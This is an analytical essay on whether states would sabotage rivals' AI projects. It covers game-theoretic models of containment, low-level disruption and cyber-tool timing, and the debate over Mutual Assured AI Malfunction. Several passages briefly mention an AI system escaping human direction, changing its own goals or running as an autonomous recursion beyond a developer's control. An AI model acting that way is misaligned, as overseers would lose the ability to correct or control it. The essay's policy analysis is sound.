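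In *Hedging for Better Bets* (2019), the political scientist Brandon Yoder models two states that do not know whether their interests conflict, while power shifts from one to the other. The declining state adopts a policy of limited containment even if the rising state cooperates. This policy slows the other state's rise but stops short of war. For AI, it could mean restricting the sale of advanced chips to a rival that has so far done nothing threatening.

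An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose a hostile rising state can either seize something worth 6 now, after which the declining state will block any further rise, or act friendly, grow stronger and take something worth 10 later. It will act friendly. If limited containment halves the later gain to 5, the hostile state does better to seize the 6 now and reveal its hostility. A friendly state does not want what it could seize, so it keeps cooperating.

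The declining state can then learn from cooperation because some hostile states no longer fake it. If it initially thought the other state was as likely to be hostile as not, and containment leads four out of five hostile states to reveal themselves, the chance that a state that still cooperates is hostile falls to one in six. In Yoder's model, these signals are enough to dissuade the declining state from preventive war, even when the shift in power is large. Preventive war remains rational only if the declining state knows that the other's goals conflict with its own.

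The drawback is that friendly states face containment too, so two states with compatible goals will compete to a limited extent. Schram and Yoder's more recent model, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, lets the declining state choose any response from doing nothing, through limited "hassling", to full-scale war. They find that the option of limited responses prevents war and lets the rising state show its intentions by holding back. Other formal work on limited conflict is less encouraging, because cheap and precise means of attack can provoke reactions that escalate the conflict, sometimes to war.

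*The Uncertainty of Decline*, Yoder's 2013 doctoral dissertation, offers some historical support for the theory. It examines four cases of great-power decline, including British opposition to a rising Germany in the 1890s, and the cases largely fitted his hypotheses. But there is little sign that leaders used the theory deliberately, since they were mostly unaware that limited opposition could teach them anything about a rival's aims. A government that contains a rival without watching how the rival responds misses that information.

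The method would be hard to apply to AI. Yoder notes that a state can explain away threatening behaviour by attributing it to a goal its rival cares less about. A government building a huge data centre can say it wants economic growth, and this would be hard to disprove because civilian and military AI are "virtually indistinguishable", as the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe write in the RAND collection. Learning a rival's intentions is also different from learning how close its project is. A friendly government could still lose control of a dangerous system, and an attacker worried about that would want to know about the system itself.

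### Warnings that arrive too late

The main objection to all these policies is that waiting is safe only if a warning arrives before the crossing and an attack would still work then. In the example, the attacker could always strike successfully after the report. If there were only a 50% chance that it could, and it lost 100 otherwise, the bar for attacking at once would fall from 17.7% to about 6.7%. With a 40% chance, the bar would fall to less than 2%, and waiting would lose nearly all its value.

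IAPS replies most directly, arguing that a rival will probably have time to notice and respond if AI takes months or years to advance from roughly human ability to far beyond it. An unexpected jump, such as a breakthrough in algorithms, could catch the rival unprepared, but IAPS would find this surprising because progress has been fairly steady. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on past trends continuing through the period when they matter most and on outsiders being able to recognise the signs.

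A government may also notice a warning but have too little time to act on it carefully. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government after the arrival of an "AGI". Their advice depended on how much time they thought there was. Those who believed that AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. A government that waits for a warning may therefore have to decide in a hurry, with less scrutiny than it would have given an early attack. It can reduce this danger by agreeing in advance what it would do, although some means of attack expire if unused.

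The target's actions also affect whether a later attack would work. If it is moving its project to better-protected sites, an attacker that waits for a report may find the opportunity gone. Making the project more resilient could therefore prompt an earlier attack, at least while the project is still exposed. Alternatively, the target could deliberately leave its project vulnerable so that rivals can safely wait. Mueller mentions this as a possible form of reassurance but doubts that it would be easy, because American AI is large, partly redundant and mostly private. He also observes that a state cannot maximise both protection and reassuring vulnerability.

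If a state waits and no warning comes, it may still survive its rival crossing the threshold. IAPS shares Fearon's doubt that AI could easily neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, and adds that governments can keep the systems that control those weapons off outside networks. The US, China or Russia could then still deter a rival that had crossed the threshold unseen. A state without nuclear weapons would lack this protection, though it would also run a greater risk by attacking a nuclear power first.

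## The case that gradual progress brings constant low-level disruption

An attacker that waits for a warning still plans to act at a particular moment. If AI progress is gradual, that moment never comes. Instead, for as long as the attacker is behind, it loses some trade, influence and military strength in each period. It has little reason to risk war over a loss it can tolerate, but it may have reason to keep slowing its rival slightly.

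### A gap with no deadline

Suppose the attacker loses $v$ per period for each unit of the gap. Each period, the attacker chooses an amount $s$ of low-level disruption, which closes $s$ units of the gap and costs $(k/2)s^2$. Doubling the disruption quadruples the cost, because the attacker uses its cheapest and least visible opportunities first. The target repairs some of the damage, so only a share $\rho$ of the effect lasts from one period to the next.

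A unit of disruption is therefore worth $v$ now, $\delta\rho v$ next period, $(\delta\rho)^2 v$ the period after, and so on, where $\delta$ is the discount factor from the earlier examples. These amounts add up to $v/(1-\delta\rho)$. The attacker should add disruption until one more unit would cost as much as it is worth. That cost is $ks$, so the best level is

$$s = \frac{v}{k\,(1-\delta\rho)}.$$

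With $v=1$, $k=10$, $\delta=0.95$ and $\rho=0.8$, this is about 0.42. The attacker gives up 0.87 in payoff for each period's disruption and gains 1.74 over time. If the attacker keeps it up, the gap settles about two units narrower than it would without disruption.

The best level of disruption is the same in every period because the formula doesn't include the date, the size of the gap or the target's speed. If each unit of the gap became 2% more costly every period, disruption would start at about 0.44 and rise by 2% a period, so there would still be nothing like a deadline. There is also no reason to save up for one big attack. Putting ten periods' worth of disruption into a single attack would raise the cost from 8.7 to 87, for a benefit of about 17.

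The best level depends heavily on how long the damage lasts.

| Share of the effect that survives each period | Best level of disruption | Net gain from each period's disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 1.03 | 5.3 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 20 |

Disruption that the target can repair within a period is hardly worth causing. Permanent damage on the scale of the bottom rows would be difficult to pass off as ordinary faults, and the target would probably not treat it as minor, so those rows are less attractive than they look.

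### When every act carries a fixed cost

In the example so far, a tiny act of sabotage brings the attacker almost no loss. A real act carries some danger however small it is, because the target may trace it and the conflict may escalate. Suppose each act has a 1% chance of setting off a crisis in which the attacker would lose 100. That adds a fixed expected loss of 1 to every act, which is more than the net gain of 0.87, so the attacker should do nothing. If the chance is 0.5%, the fixed expected loss is 0.5, and the attacker should carry on at 0.42 in every period, because a fixed loss affects whether to act but not how much to do.

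Occasional large attacks work better than constant small ones when a large attack takes little more effort than a small one. Suppose the target gains one unit per period, the attacker loses an amount equal to the gap each period, and an attack of any size closes the gap but adds a loss of 8. Attacking every period gives an average loss of 8 per period. Attacking every fourth period lets the gap reach three units between attacks but lowers the average loss to 3.5, slightly less than attacking every third or fifth period. If each attack instead adds a loss of 50, the best interval is ten periods. A shopkeeper who pays a fixed fee for each delivery likewise does best to order rarely and in bulk.

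Gradual progress leads to constant disruption only if small acts of sabotage are easy to carry out and hard to trace. Otherwise, a rational attacker would stay quiet for long stretches between larger attacks, or never attack.

### Using a tool now or saving it

The attacker in these examples always has the means to act, but in practice an attack tool often stops working once the target has seen it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when the owner of such a tool should use it, whether for spying or sabotage.

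They assume that the owner knows the current *stakes*, meaning how much it would gain by using the tool today. It does not know what the stakes will be later, only how often stakes of each size come up. It sets a bar, $T$, and uses the tool whenever the stakes reach it. Persistence, $P$, and stealth, $S$, are the tool's chances of surviving a period unused and used. The discount factor is $w$, and $G(T)$ is the average gain on the occasions when the owner uses the tool. The value of owning the tool is then

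$$V = \Pr(\text{stakes}\ge T)\,[\,G(T)+wSV\,] + [\,1-\Pr(\text{stakes}\ge T)\,]\,wPV.$$

When the stakes reach the bar, the owner collects the gain and has a chance $S$ of keeping the tool. Otherwise it gains nothing and keeps the tool with probability $P$. Solving for $V$ gives

$$V = \frac{\Pr(\text{stakes}\ge T)\,G(T)}{1-wP+\Pr(\text{stakes}\ge T)\,w(P-S)}.$$

Take $w=0.9$ and $S=0.3$, and let the stakes be 1 nine times in ten and 20 otherwise.

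| Persistence | Value if the owner holds back for stakes of 20 | Value if it uses the tool at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

With high persistence, holding the tool back is worth twice as much as using it immediately, even though it has only a 53% chance of surviving until the stakes are high. With low persistence, it will probably be useless before then, so the owner should use it now. The better choice changes at a persistence of about 0.58. Axelrod and Iliev expect stealth to be lower than persistence. The bottom row doesn't meet that condition, but immediate use is still better if stealth is 0.1, with a value of 3.2 compared with 2.4 for holding back.

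In their example, a die roll sets the stakes from 1 to 6, and stealth is half of persistence. The best threshold for using the tool rises from stakes of 1 when persistence is 0.1 to stakes of 4 when persistence is 1. With persistence fixed at 0.8, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1, because an owner that can use its tool again has less reason to save it. They also expect a thriving market in undiscovered software flaws to reduce persistence, since someone else may find the same flaw and sell it to the target. Owners would then use their tools sooner.

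If the stakes never change, waiting has no benefit, so the best policy is to use the tool at once and for as long as it works. With constant stakes $x$, always using the tool is worth $V = x/(1-wS)$ to its owner. Using it now is worth $x + wSV$, which equals $V$, and waiting one period is worth $wPV$. Using it now is therefore better whenever $wP < 1$, which is always true.

When the decisive threshold is known, the stakes peak in the last month when sabotage is still useful, so an attacker with a durable tool should save it until then. Under gradual progress, the rival will be about as far ahead next month as this month, so holding the tool in reserve only lets it lose value.

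When an attacker's means of attack expire, a hidden threshold can lead to the same steady stream of small attacks as no threshold. The stakes are uneven, but the attacker cannot tell when they are high, whereas Axelrod and Iliev assume that it can. In the example with stakes of 1 and 20, an attacker that cannot tell them apart can only act on the average of 2.9, so it should use its tool at once. The tool is then worth 4.0, compared with 8.2 for an attacker that can tell them apart.

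Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four cases. The closest to constant low-level activity is Chinese military espionage against American companies, which continued for years although the targets often discovered it. They suggest that China did not save its tools for a time when more was at stake because it expected the tools to expire soon or expected some targets to be slow to notice. Constant stakes would also explain the choice, because there is new technology worth stealing every year.

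Axelrod and Iliev think China wasted a durable weapon on a minor quarrel in 2010, when it halted rare-earth exports to Japan after Japan detained a fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but the US, Japan and others then invested in production elsewhere. The weapon lasted longer than Axelrod and Iliev thought, since Chinese export controls on rare earths alarmed manufacturers again in 2025.

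### What discovery costs

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, call Axelrod and Iliev's model an excellent start but incomplete. They object that it never properly defines the stakes, and that people in a polarised political environment treat every situation as high-stakes. A government that hears every month that the AI race is at a decisive point might well do the same. The stakes would then always look high, and its best choice under the model would be to attack at once.

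They also object that the stakes in the model are independent of time, when tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's. This matters more if there is a decisive threshold, because the stakes would rise as it came closer. If the gap is steady, it is reasonable to assume that tomorrow will resemble today.

Their most damaging objection is that the model leaves out what happens after an operation is discovered. They give the example of the alleged American tapping of German Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, which harmed relations between the two countries once Germany found out. They warn that a model that counts only gains may encourage states to use cyber weapons "early and often".

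In their own model, the attacker gains $G$ in each period the tool remains undiscovered and loses $L$ in each period after its discovery. If both amounts are constant, the attacker should use the tool immediately or never. Delay shrinks the gain faster than the loss, because the tool may expire in the meantime, while its discovery would cause just as much anger. With $w=0.9$, immediate use is worthwhile only if $G$ is more than 6.3 times $L$ when $S=0.3$, or more than 0.9 times $L$ when $S=0.9$.

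If the stakes are spread evenly over time, any sabotage worth doing is worth doing now. But the small gains from slowing a rival slightly could easily fail the test at 6.3. Whether sabotage is worth doing at all depends on how likely the target is to discover it and how long the target would resent it.

Paulson and Griffin also let the gain rise and fall at random, and simulate 10,000 histories of ten periods each. With small random steps, the best date to attack is typically the last period, and with steps ten times as large, it is usually around the first. These results are of limited use to an attacker, because Paulson and Griffin pick the best date for each history after seeing all of it. But they show that the historical cases are weak evidence for either model, because Axelrod and Iliev explain early use by high stakes, high stealth or low persistence, while Paulson and Griffin can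 explain it by uncertainty about future gains.

### Contests without a last round

Economists have studied sabotage mostly in contests that end, such as promotions and sports. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) surveys this work. In contests with three or more players, rivals usually aim most of their sabotage at the most able player. Players who expect sabotage put in less effort, and some of the best may not enter. In laboratory experiments, players who led going into the final round suffered more sabotage, and the prospect of it made people work less early on.

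Gürtler and Münster (2010), in *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, model three players competing over two rounds. In the second round, the two trailing players sabotage the leader if the leader is still within reach. If all three start level, nobody works or sabotages in the first round, since a lead would only make its holder a target. Most of the sabotage happens in the final round, much as it does when everyone knows the date of a decisive threshold.

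Without an end date there is less reason to hold back. *Chasing Contests* (2024) analyses a race without sabotage between a leader and a chaser, and finds that delaying the start can be optimal only if there is a fixed deadline. With no deadline, the chaser can exert effort continuously, although the analysis considers only strategies that stay constant within each stage. In *Uncertainty-driven symmetry-breaking and stochastic stability in a generic differential game of lobbying* (2021), Boucekkine, Prieur and colleagues model two lobbyists who push the same law in opposite directions at every date, with costs and benefits much like those in the disruption example. The game always has an equilibrium in which both sides behave alike. If random shocks are large enough, it also has equilibria in which they behave differently, so two equal rivals might not disrupt each other equally.

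Delgado-Vega and Lee (2024) reach a bleaker result in *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict*. In their model, people who share something valuable can either help it grow or fight over their shares. Growth eventually stops, and they then fight forever over what there is.

None of these models is about AI, but *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes a rivalry over AI with no finish line, in which each nation builds up its own computing hardware, electricity supply and skilled workforce and may try to degrade its rival's. Clancy and Naugle expect each nation's AI capability to grow quickly and then level off as these resources run short. A rival's interference could bring on the shortage sooner. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects without numbers, so it gives a motive for constant disruption but no estimate of how much to expect. It also leaves out improvements in how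 efficiently developers use these resources, which could undo much of the damage.

### Retaliation and better defences

The target can do the same in return. If both sides disrupt each other at the level of 0.42, the gap between them does not change. Each side loses 0.87 per period for no gain, and both AI industries run below capacity. Both would be better off if both stopped, but each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, as in the single-round game in which Root finds mutual sabotage dominant.

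Rivals can avoid mutual sabotage in a rivalry with no last round, though not in a single round. Each side can hold back and threaten to resume sabotage permanently if it catches the other cheating. A side that cheats gains 0.87 for one period, but would lose about 16.5 from a permanent return to mutual sabotage. If there were a known last round, the threat would not be credible in that round or, working backwards, in any earlier one.

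The bargain depends on detecting cheating. With these numbers, secret sabotage is worthwhile if the chance of exposure is below about 5% per period. Low-level disruption is hard to trace, so the chance may often be that low. It would be higher if the target invested in finding out who caused its failures.

Retaliation could also make the disruption steadily worse. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) summarises Lewis Richardson's equations for arms races, in which each side builds more weapons as its rival's stock grows but is held back by the cost of its own. In a similar model of sabotage, if each side does 0.42 plus half of what its rival did in the last period, both levels settle at 0.84. If each side instead adds all of what its rival did, or more, the level rises without limit, and eventually one of the acts is no longer minor.

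Better defences raise the attacker's costs. If they double $k$, the best level of disruption falls from 0.42 to 0.21 and the net gain falls from 0.87 to 0.43, so an attacker with a fixed cost of 0.5 per act would stop. Faster repairs would help even more. If only half of the effect survived each period, the net gain would drop to 0.18.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that cyberattacks, or the threat of them, can keep a leader from rushing ahead, but warns that developers might use AI to improve their security enough to reliably prevent such attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that sabotage slows AI development only while security is weak enough for states to see and damage one another's projects. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep the technology from non-state actors, which leaves a narrow range. If defences improve faster than attacks,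 constant disruption would be temporary.

But defences cost money too. Chowdhury and Gürtler count spending on protection against sabotage among the losses that sabotage causes, and as one that economists have hardly studied. A target that diverts engineers and money to security may slow down even if every later attack fails. This gives a lagging attacker another reason to keep up the pressure, provided the security spending comes at the expense of progress.

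### Small acts that add up to a crisis

In the earlier example, an attacker should accept a 0.5% chance of a crisis per period, but the chance of at least one crisis is about 21% over 48 periods and 39% over 100. The attacker can therefore reason soundly at every step and still have a good chance of causing the crisis it was trying to avoid. The calculation also assumes that every act is equally dangerous, but a target might ignore the first ten and respond to the eleventh, or mistake one of them for the start of a disabling attack.

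Limited attacks may make a large war less likely, as in Schram and Yoder's model. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, compares such "hassling", which includes air strikes on single sites, to a steam valve. *Hassling as Money Burning* gives another reason states tolerate minor, inconclusive fighting. If the harassment would continue even after a major war, winning that war would be worth less, so the declining state is less tempted to start it. Either way, constant disruption of AI projects would substitute for a disabling attack.

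Schram's main result, however, is that when a rival becomes visibly better at limited attacks, or "hassling", there can be more war as well as more hassling. In his model the rising state does not know how good its rival is at hassling, and it chooses how fast to arm at the risk of a limited attack or a war. If the rival visibly improves, the rising state may conclude that limited attacks are the worst it is likely to face, and arm faster. Schram thinks this helps explain why Saddam Hussein kept weapons inspectors out of Iraq. After the four-day American bombing campaign of 1998, Saddam could expect another limited strike, but the United States invaded in 2003.

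An AI developer could make the same mistake. After years of minor sabotage, it may assume that a faster project will bring more of the same, even though the attacker may by then have decided that small acts are not enough. *Preventive War*, an opinion piece from the BESA Center, an Israeli research centre, likewise argues that the "cheaper" limited operations Israel relied on against Hamas and Hezbollah no longer suffice, and that preventive war must return to the centre of its planning.

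The length of a conflict is itself a danger when both sides have nuclear weapons. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models conventional wars in which the length of the fighting affects the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange. Sabotage is very different from conventional war, and its risk per month is surely much lower. But if AI progress is gradual, the attacker has no reason to stop, so even a low monthly risk would add up over a very long time.

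### Theft and sabotage at AI firms

Much of the interference with AI firms that came to light in 2026 was theft. In September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of trying to copy the capabilities of its Claude models by training on their answers. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, made through over 3,500 accounts it called fraudulent. These accusations come from a competitor and concern firms, not governments.

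A case with a closer link to a state emerged in October. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint caught a China-aligned group impersonating an Anthropic employee and a former White House official. The group was after the logins of AI policy experts, which suggests it wanted to learn what Americans were planning rather than damage an AI system.

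Theft and sabotage both narrow a capability gap, but theft does so by raising the thief's capability and leaves the target's intact, which suits a fast follower. The disruption model suggests another reason for a lagging state to prefer theft. The target gradually repairs the damage from sabotage, whereas stolen knowledge lasts until it is out of date. If 95% of the value of a theft survived each period, against 80% for sabotage, the best level of theft would be about two and a half times the best level of sabotage at the same cost. Theft probably costs less as well, since governments have long tolerated espionage more than they would tolerate sabotage.

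The open attacks of 2026 do not fit the pattern of low-level disruption. Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in March were unmistakable acts of war. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, Iran later named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets and threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates, but did not strike it.

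The lack of well-documented peacetime sabotage is only modest evidence against the steady-disruption view. Successful low-level disruption would look like equipment failures and software bugs, and a firm that suspected a foreign government might not want its investors to know. Governments may also be able to carry out sabotage but be holding back. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low, because an attacker may be waiting for a better occasion. An attacker that waits for this reason must expect the stakes to rise.

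## The case that sabotage threats deter without a clear threshold

An attacker may gain more by threatening sabotage than by carrying it out, if the target believes it will attack once a project goes too far. A threat that works makes the attack unnecessary. But a threat needs a condition, and when the decisive threshold is hidden or absent, neither side can say exactly what "too far" means.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

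Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the leading AI powers already live under the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. Their name for the situation, MAIM, echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the standoff in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself.

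*Superintelligence Strategy* calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) the default because nobody has to set it up. A state that races for superintelligence may lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Rivals lose either way, so they have a motive to stop the project. They also have the means, since large data centres are hard to protect. Burying the data centres would multiply construction time by three to five and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still reach the project, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

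Only one rival needs to be willing to carry out sabotage. If three rivals each had an independent 40% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acted would be 78%. The real figure may be lower, because each rival may hope that another will take the risk.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on a ladder:

1. Espionage against the project.
2. Covert sabotage that degrades its work.
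3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical strikes on the same targets, which they think will probably be unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to stay stable only if states manage it carefully. In 1972 the US and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences against missiles, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that states will not fortify their AI data centres. They also want each side to make known the steps by which it would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. Other measures, such as building data centres far from cities, would limit the damage if deterrence failed. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer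 service, and AI systems might one day carry them out without revealing a developer's secrets.

These measures require the target to stay exposed. According to IAPS, anyone who favours MAIM should therefore not want developers to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. At that level, rivals would see less and might turn to missiles sooner. But weak security also helps thieves and terrorists, so the target would be accepting other dangers to reassure its rivals.

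### How a blurred trigger can hold a rival back

Suppose the target can take its project anywhere from 0 to 100 on a scale of capability, and each point is worth 1 to it. The attacker will sabotage the project if it passes a trigger level. The target would then lose everything it had gained plus another 20. If the target knows that the trigger is at 60, it stops just short of 60.

Now suppose the target knows only that the trigger lies somewhere between $a$ and $b$, with every point equally likely. If it goes to a point $x$ in that range, its average payoff is

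$$\frac{b-x}{b-a}\,x \;-\; \frac{x-a}{b-a}\,20.$$

This is highest at $x=(b-20)/2$. If that point is below $a$, the target does best to stop at $a$, where it is still safe.

| Where the target thinks the trigger lies | How far it goes | Chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60 | Just short of 60 | 0% |
| 50 to 70 | 50 | 0% |
| 40 to 80 | 40 | 0% |
| 30 to 90 | 35 | 8% |
| 20 to 100 | 40 | 25% |

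The average trigger is 60 in every row, but the target stops earlier under moderate uncertainty than it does with a precise line. With a range of 40 to 80, moving from 40 to 41 gains the target 1 but carries a one in 40 chance of losing about 60, so it stops at 40. With a range of 20 to 100, the target has much less to lose at the lower edge and each step is less likely to trigger sabotage, so it takes the risk and continues. A vague threat therefore works best against a target that already has something valuable to lose, and only if the range is not too wide.

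A vague threat also has to be more believable. Suppose the target suspects that the attacker would never respond. With a precise line at 60, the target stops there if it thinks the chance of a response is at least one in three. With a range of 40 to 80, it stops at 40 only if it thinks that chance is at least two in three, and below about 49% it goes all the way to 100. The target gives up more by complying with the vague threat, so it has more reason to bet that the attacker is bluffing.

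### Sharp lines, vague lines and misreading

A sharp red line lets a target avoid provoking an attack by accident, but it also lets the target build everything the line permits and stop just short of it. If the decisive threshold is 70 on some capability scale and the project gains five points a month, an attacker whose line is at 60 has two months to act after the target crosses it. A disabling attack that takes three months would come too late. The attacker therefore has to draw the line early enough to leave time to respond, but an earlier line forbids more of the ordinary work that the target values.

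A sharp line also has little advantage over a blurred one if the attacker sees the project poorly. Suppose the line is at 60, the target stops at 59, and the attacker's estimates err by up to ten points in either direction, with every error equally likely. The attacker would then conclude 45% of the time that the target had crossed the line. A target that knew this would stay at 50, just as if the trigger lay somewhere between 50 and 70.

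When the line is vague, the two sides can misread each other even if neither makes a measurement error. If the trigger lies between 40 and 80 but the target thinks the range is 60 to 100, the target will stop at 60, believing it is safe, and suffer sabotage half the time. The attacker will think its rival ignored a warning, and the target will think the attack was unprovoked. Karl Mueller argues in the RAND collection that leaders act on what they believe, whatever the facts, and here each government must act on a guess about what the other believes.

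If Mueller is also right that great wars are the easiest acts to deter, the threat of missile strikes, the most extreme option, may restrain a target less than it seems to, because the attacker has the same reason to fear escalating that far. Threats of milder action are more credible, but they give the target less to fear.

### The objection that there is no red line

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and find none that they can confidently attribute to MAIM. The first is a clear red line. AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. They warn of "salami slicing", in which the target advances by steps each too small to provoke a response.

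If the attacker loses 20 by sabotaging and only 1 from each extra point of the target's progress, no single point is worth an attack. Salami slicing is a serious problem because a target that understood this could go from 0 to 100 one point at a time. The uncertain trigger in the table restrains the target only because the target believes the attacker will eventually act, even though no particular point seems to justify it.

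Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, replied to the critics in AI Frontiers in September 2025. They say that MAIM does have a red line, an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and design their own successors. This is a sensible red line because a recursion could turn a tolerable lead into a decisive one even if the gap in time did not grow. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the US. If a recursion made research ten times faster, as Hendrycks and colleagues suppose in one illustration, the leader would make five years' worth of progress at the old pace in the six months before its rival reached the point where the recursion began.

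But recursive self-improvement may also arrive gradually. Oscar Delaney, who also wrote the IAPS paper, calls it fuzzy and continuous. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told a Hong Kong forum that it had already begun in the industry, according to a Turkish news report, DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He did not think this was a reason to slow down. If partial recursion is already here and tolerated, the red line has to be at full autonomy, and a developer could avoid crossing it by keeping a few people nominally in charge.

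At the same forum, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, proposed restricting systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. He and Hendrycks both worry about machines that escape human direction, but a system could do AI research autonomously without changing its goals, so an American developer could cross the line Hendrycks proposes without crossing Gao's.

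Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. They accept that one as vague as "AGI" would not influence anyone's behaviour, but they think governments can start with some ambiguity and reduce it through continuing talks. Their main example is the US threat to answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but nobody has taken down the US power grid.

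The example is weaker than it looks, because rivals may have had no wish to take down the grid in peacetime. It also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy, stated in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason for China not to sabotage American AI at all. If a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid, it might also protect data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja would then have to explain why China's vague threat of sabotage should deter American leaders more than America's vague threat of retaliation deters Chinese leaders.

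IAPS offers a better example of deterrence by a vague line, which is Russian aircraft and drones straying into NATO airspace. No rule sets out when a member state would shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no member ever would. The vague threat reduces incursions without ending them. Similarly, a threat of sabotage might lead its target to slow its AI development but not stop it.

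### The objection that threats make the race less stable

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticised MAIM partly because an attacker with poor intelligence might strike too soon. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They say escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative measures, and that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war. They argue that MAIM replaces a disorderly scramble to strike first with a regime of known steps and inspections.

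They are right that the motive for sabotage existed before 2025. But they also expect, and welcome, a change in norms that would make sabotaging a rival's superintelligence project more acceptable. Sabotage would then do the attacker less diplomatic harm. In the hazard rule, lowering the cost of an attack from 20 to 10 lowers the hazard rate that justifies one from 1.2% to about 0.6% per period, so the attacker would strike on weaker evidence. Inspections would have the opposite effect, because they would give the attacker a reason to wait for better information. The order of these changes therefore matters, and norms could change well before inspections begin, because a government can announce in an afternoon that it regards sabotage as legitimate, while inspections need the rival's consent and years of preparation.

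Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubt that the threat would deter. They argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts or is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going. This is the strongest of their objections, because it holds even if the threat is completely clear and believable. In the example, it corresponds to setting the trigger close to 0 and removing the extra loss of 20. Stopping is then worth almost nothing, so the target gives up little by gambling.

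Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats should attach only to especially risky paths, such as a recursion. The target could then keep most of what it wanted by choosing a safer path, which gives it something to lose. They add that a target that continued on the risky path would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. It would also reveal its intentions, much as a hostile state does under limited containment in Yoder's model. However, a state might harden its data centres only because it feared attack, and its rivals could take this as proof of aggression.

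Another difficulty is that covert sabotage may not show a rival that it has crossed a line, which is what Hendrycks and Khoja want early acts of sabotage to do. Covert sabotage is attractive because the target may put it down to ordinary faults, but a developer that blames a failed project on its own engineers learns nothing about red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not need attribution, since the risk of failure discourages investment whoever causes it. That risk could make a project less profitable, but the target still would not know what to stop doing. To communicate a red line, an attacker has to let itself be recognised, and it then loses much of the safety of acting covertly.

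### What would have to be true

Delaney's IAPS paper breaks the prediction that MAIM will happen into premises, each conditional on the ones before, and puts a probability on each.

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total loss of power if the US alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | About 60% |
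| The US then backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |
| All of these hold | About 25% |

The total is sensitive to small changes. Raising every probability by ten points gives 39%, and lowering every one by ten points gives 15%.

Timing problems could undermine deterrence at each stage. Influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence, so China might recognise the danger too late. Even if it recognised the danger in time, it might never settle on a moment to act without a clear red line. The US might then mistake a real warning for a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

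Hendrycks and Khoja had answered much of this list before Delaney compiled it, and he takes their essay into account. They doubt that governments would fail to notice, because intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. They see gradual escalation as a remedy for disbelief, since each step shows that the attacker is serious. Their first answer establishes that agencies would collect the information, but not that leaders would believe an analyst who told them that a foreign company's software was about to end their country's independence.

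Delaney's estimate is also a poor measure of deterrence, because his second premise requires China to carry out attacks. If the prospect of sabotage were enough to make the US slow down, MAIM would have achieved its best outcome, but the premise would be false. He allows for this possibility, noting that the US might choose not to race visibly if it expected attacks and expected to give way.

### Warning time and repeated sabotage

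MAIM depends heavily on how much warning states would have before they needed to act and on whether sabotage would keep working if they had to repeat it, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves both questions open.

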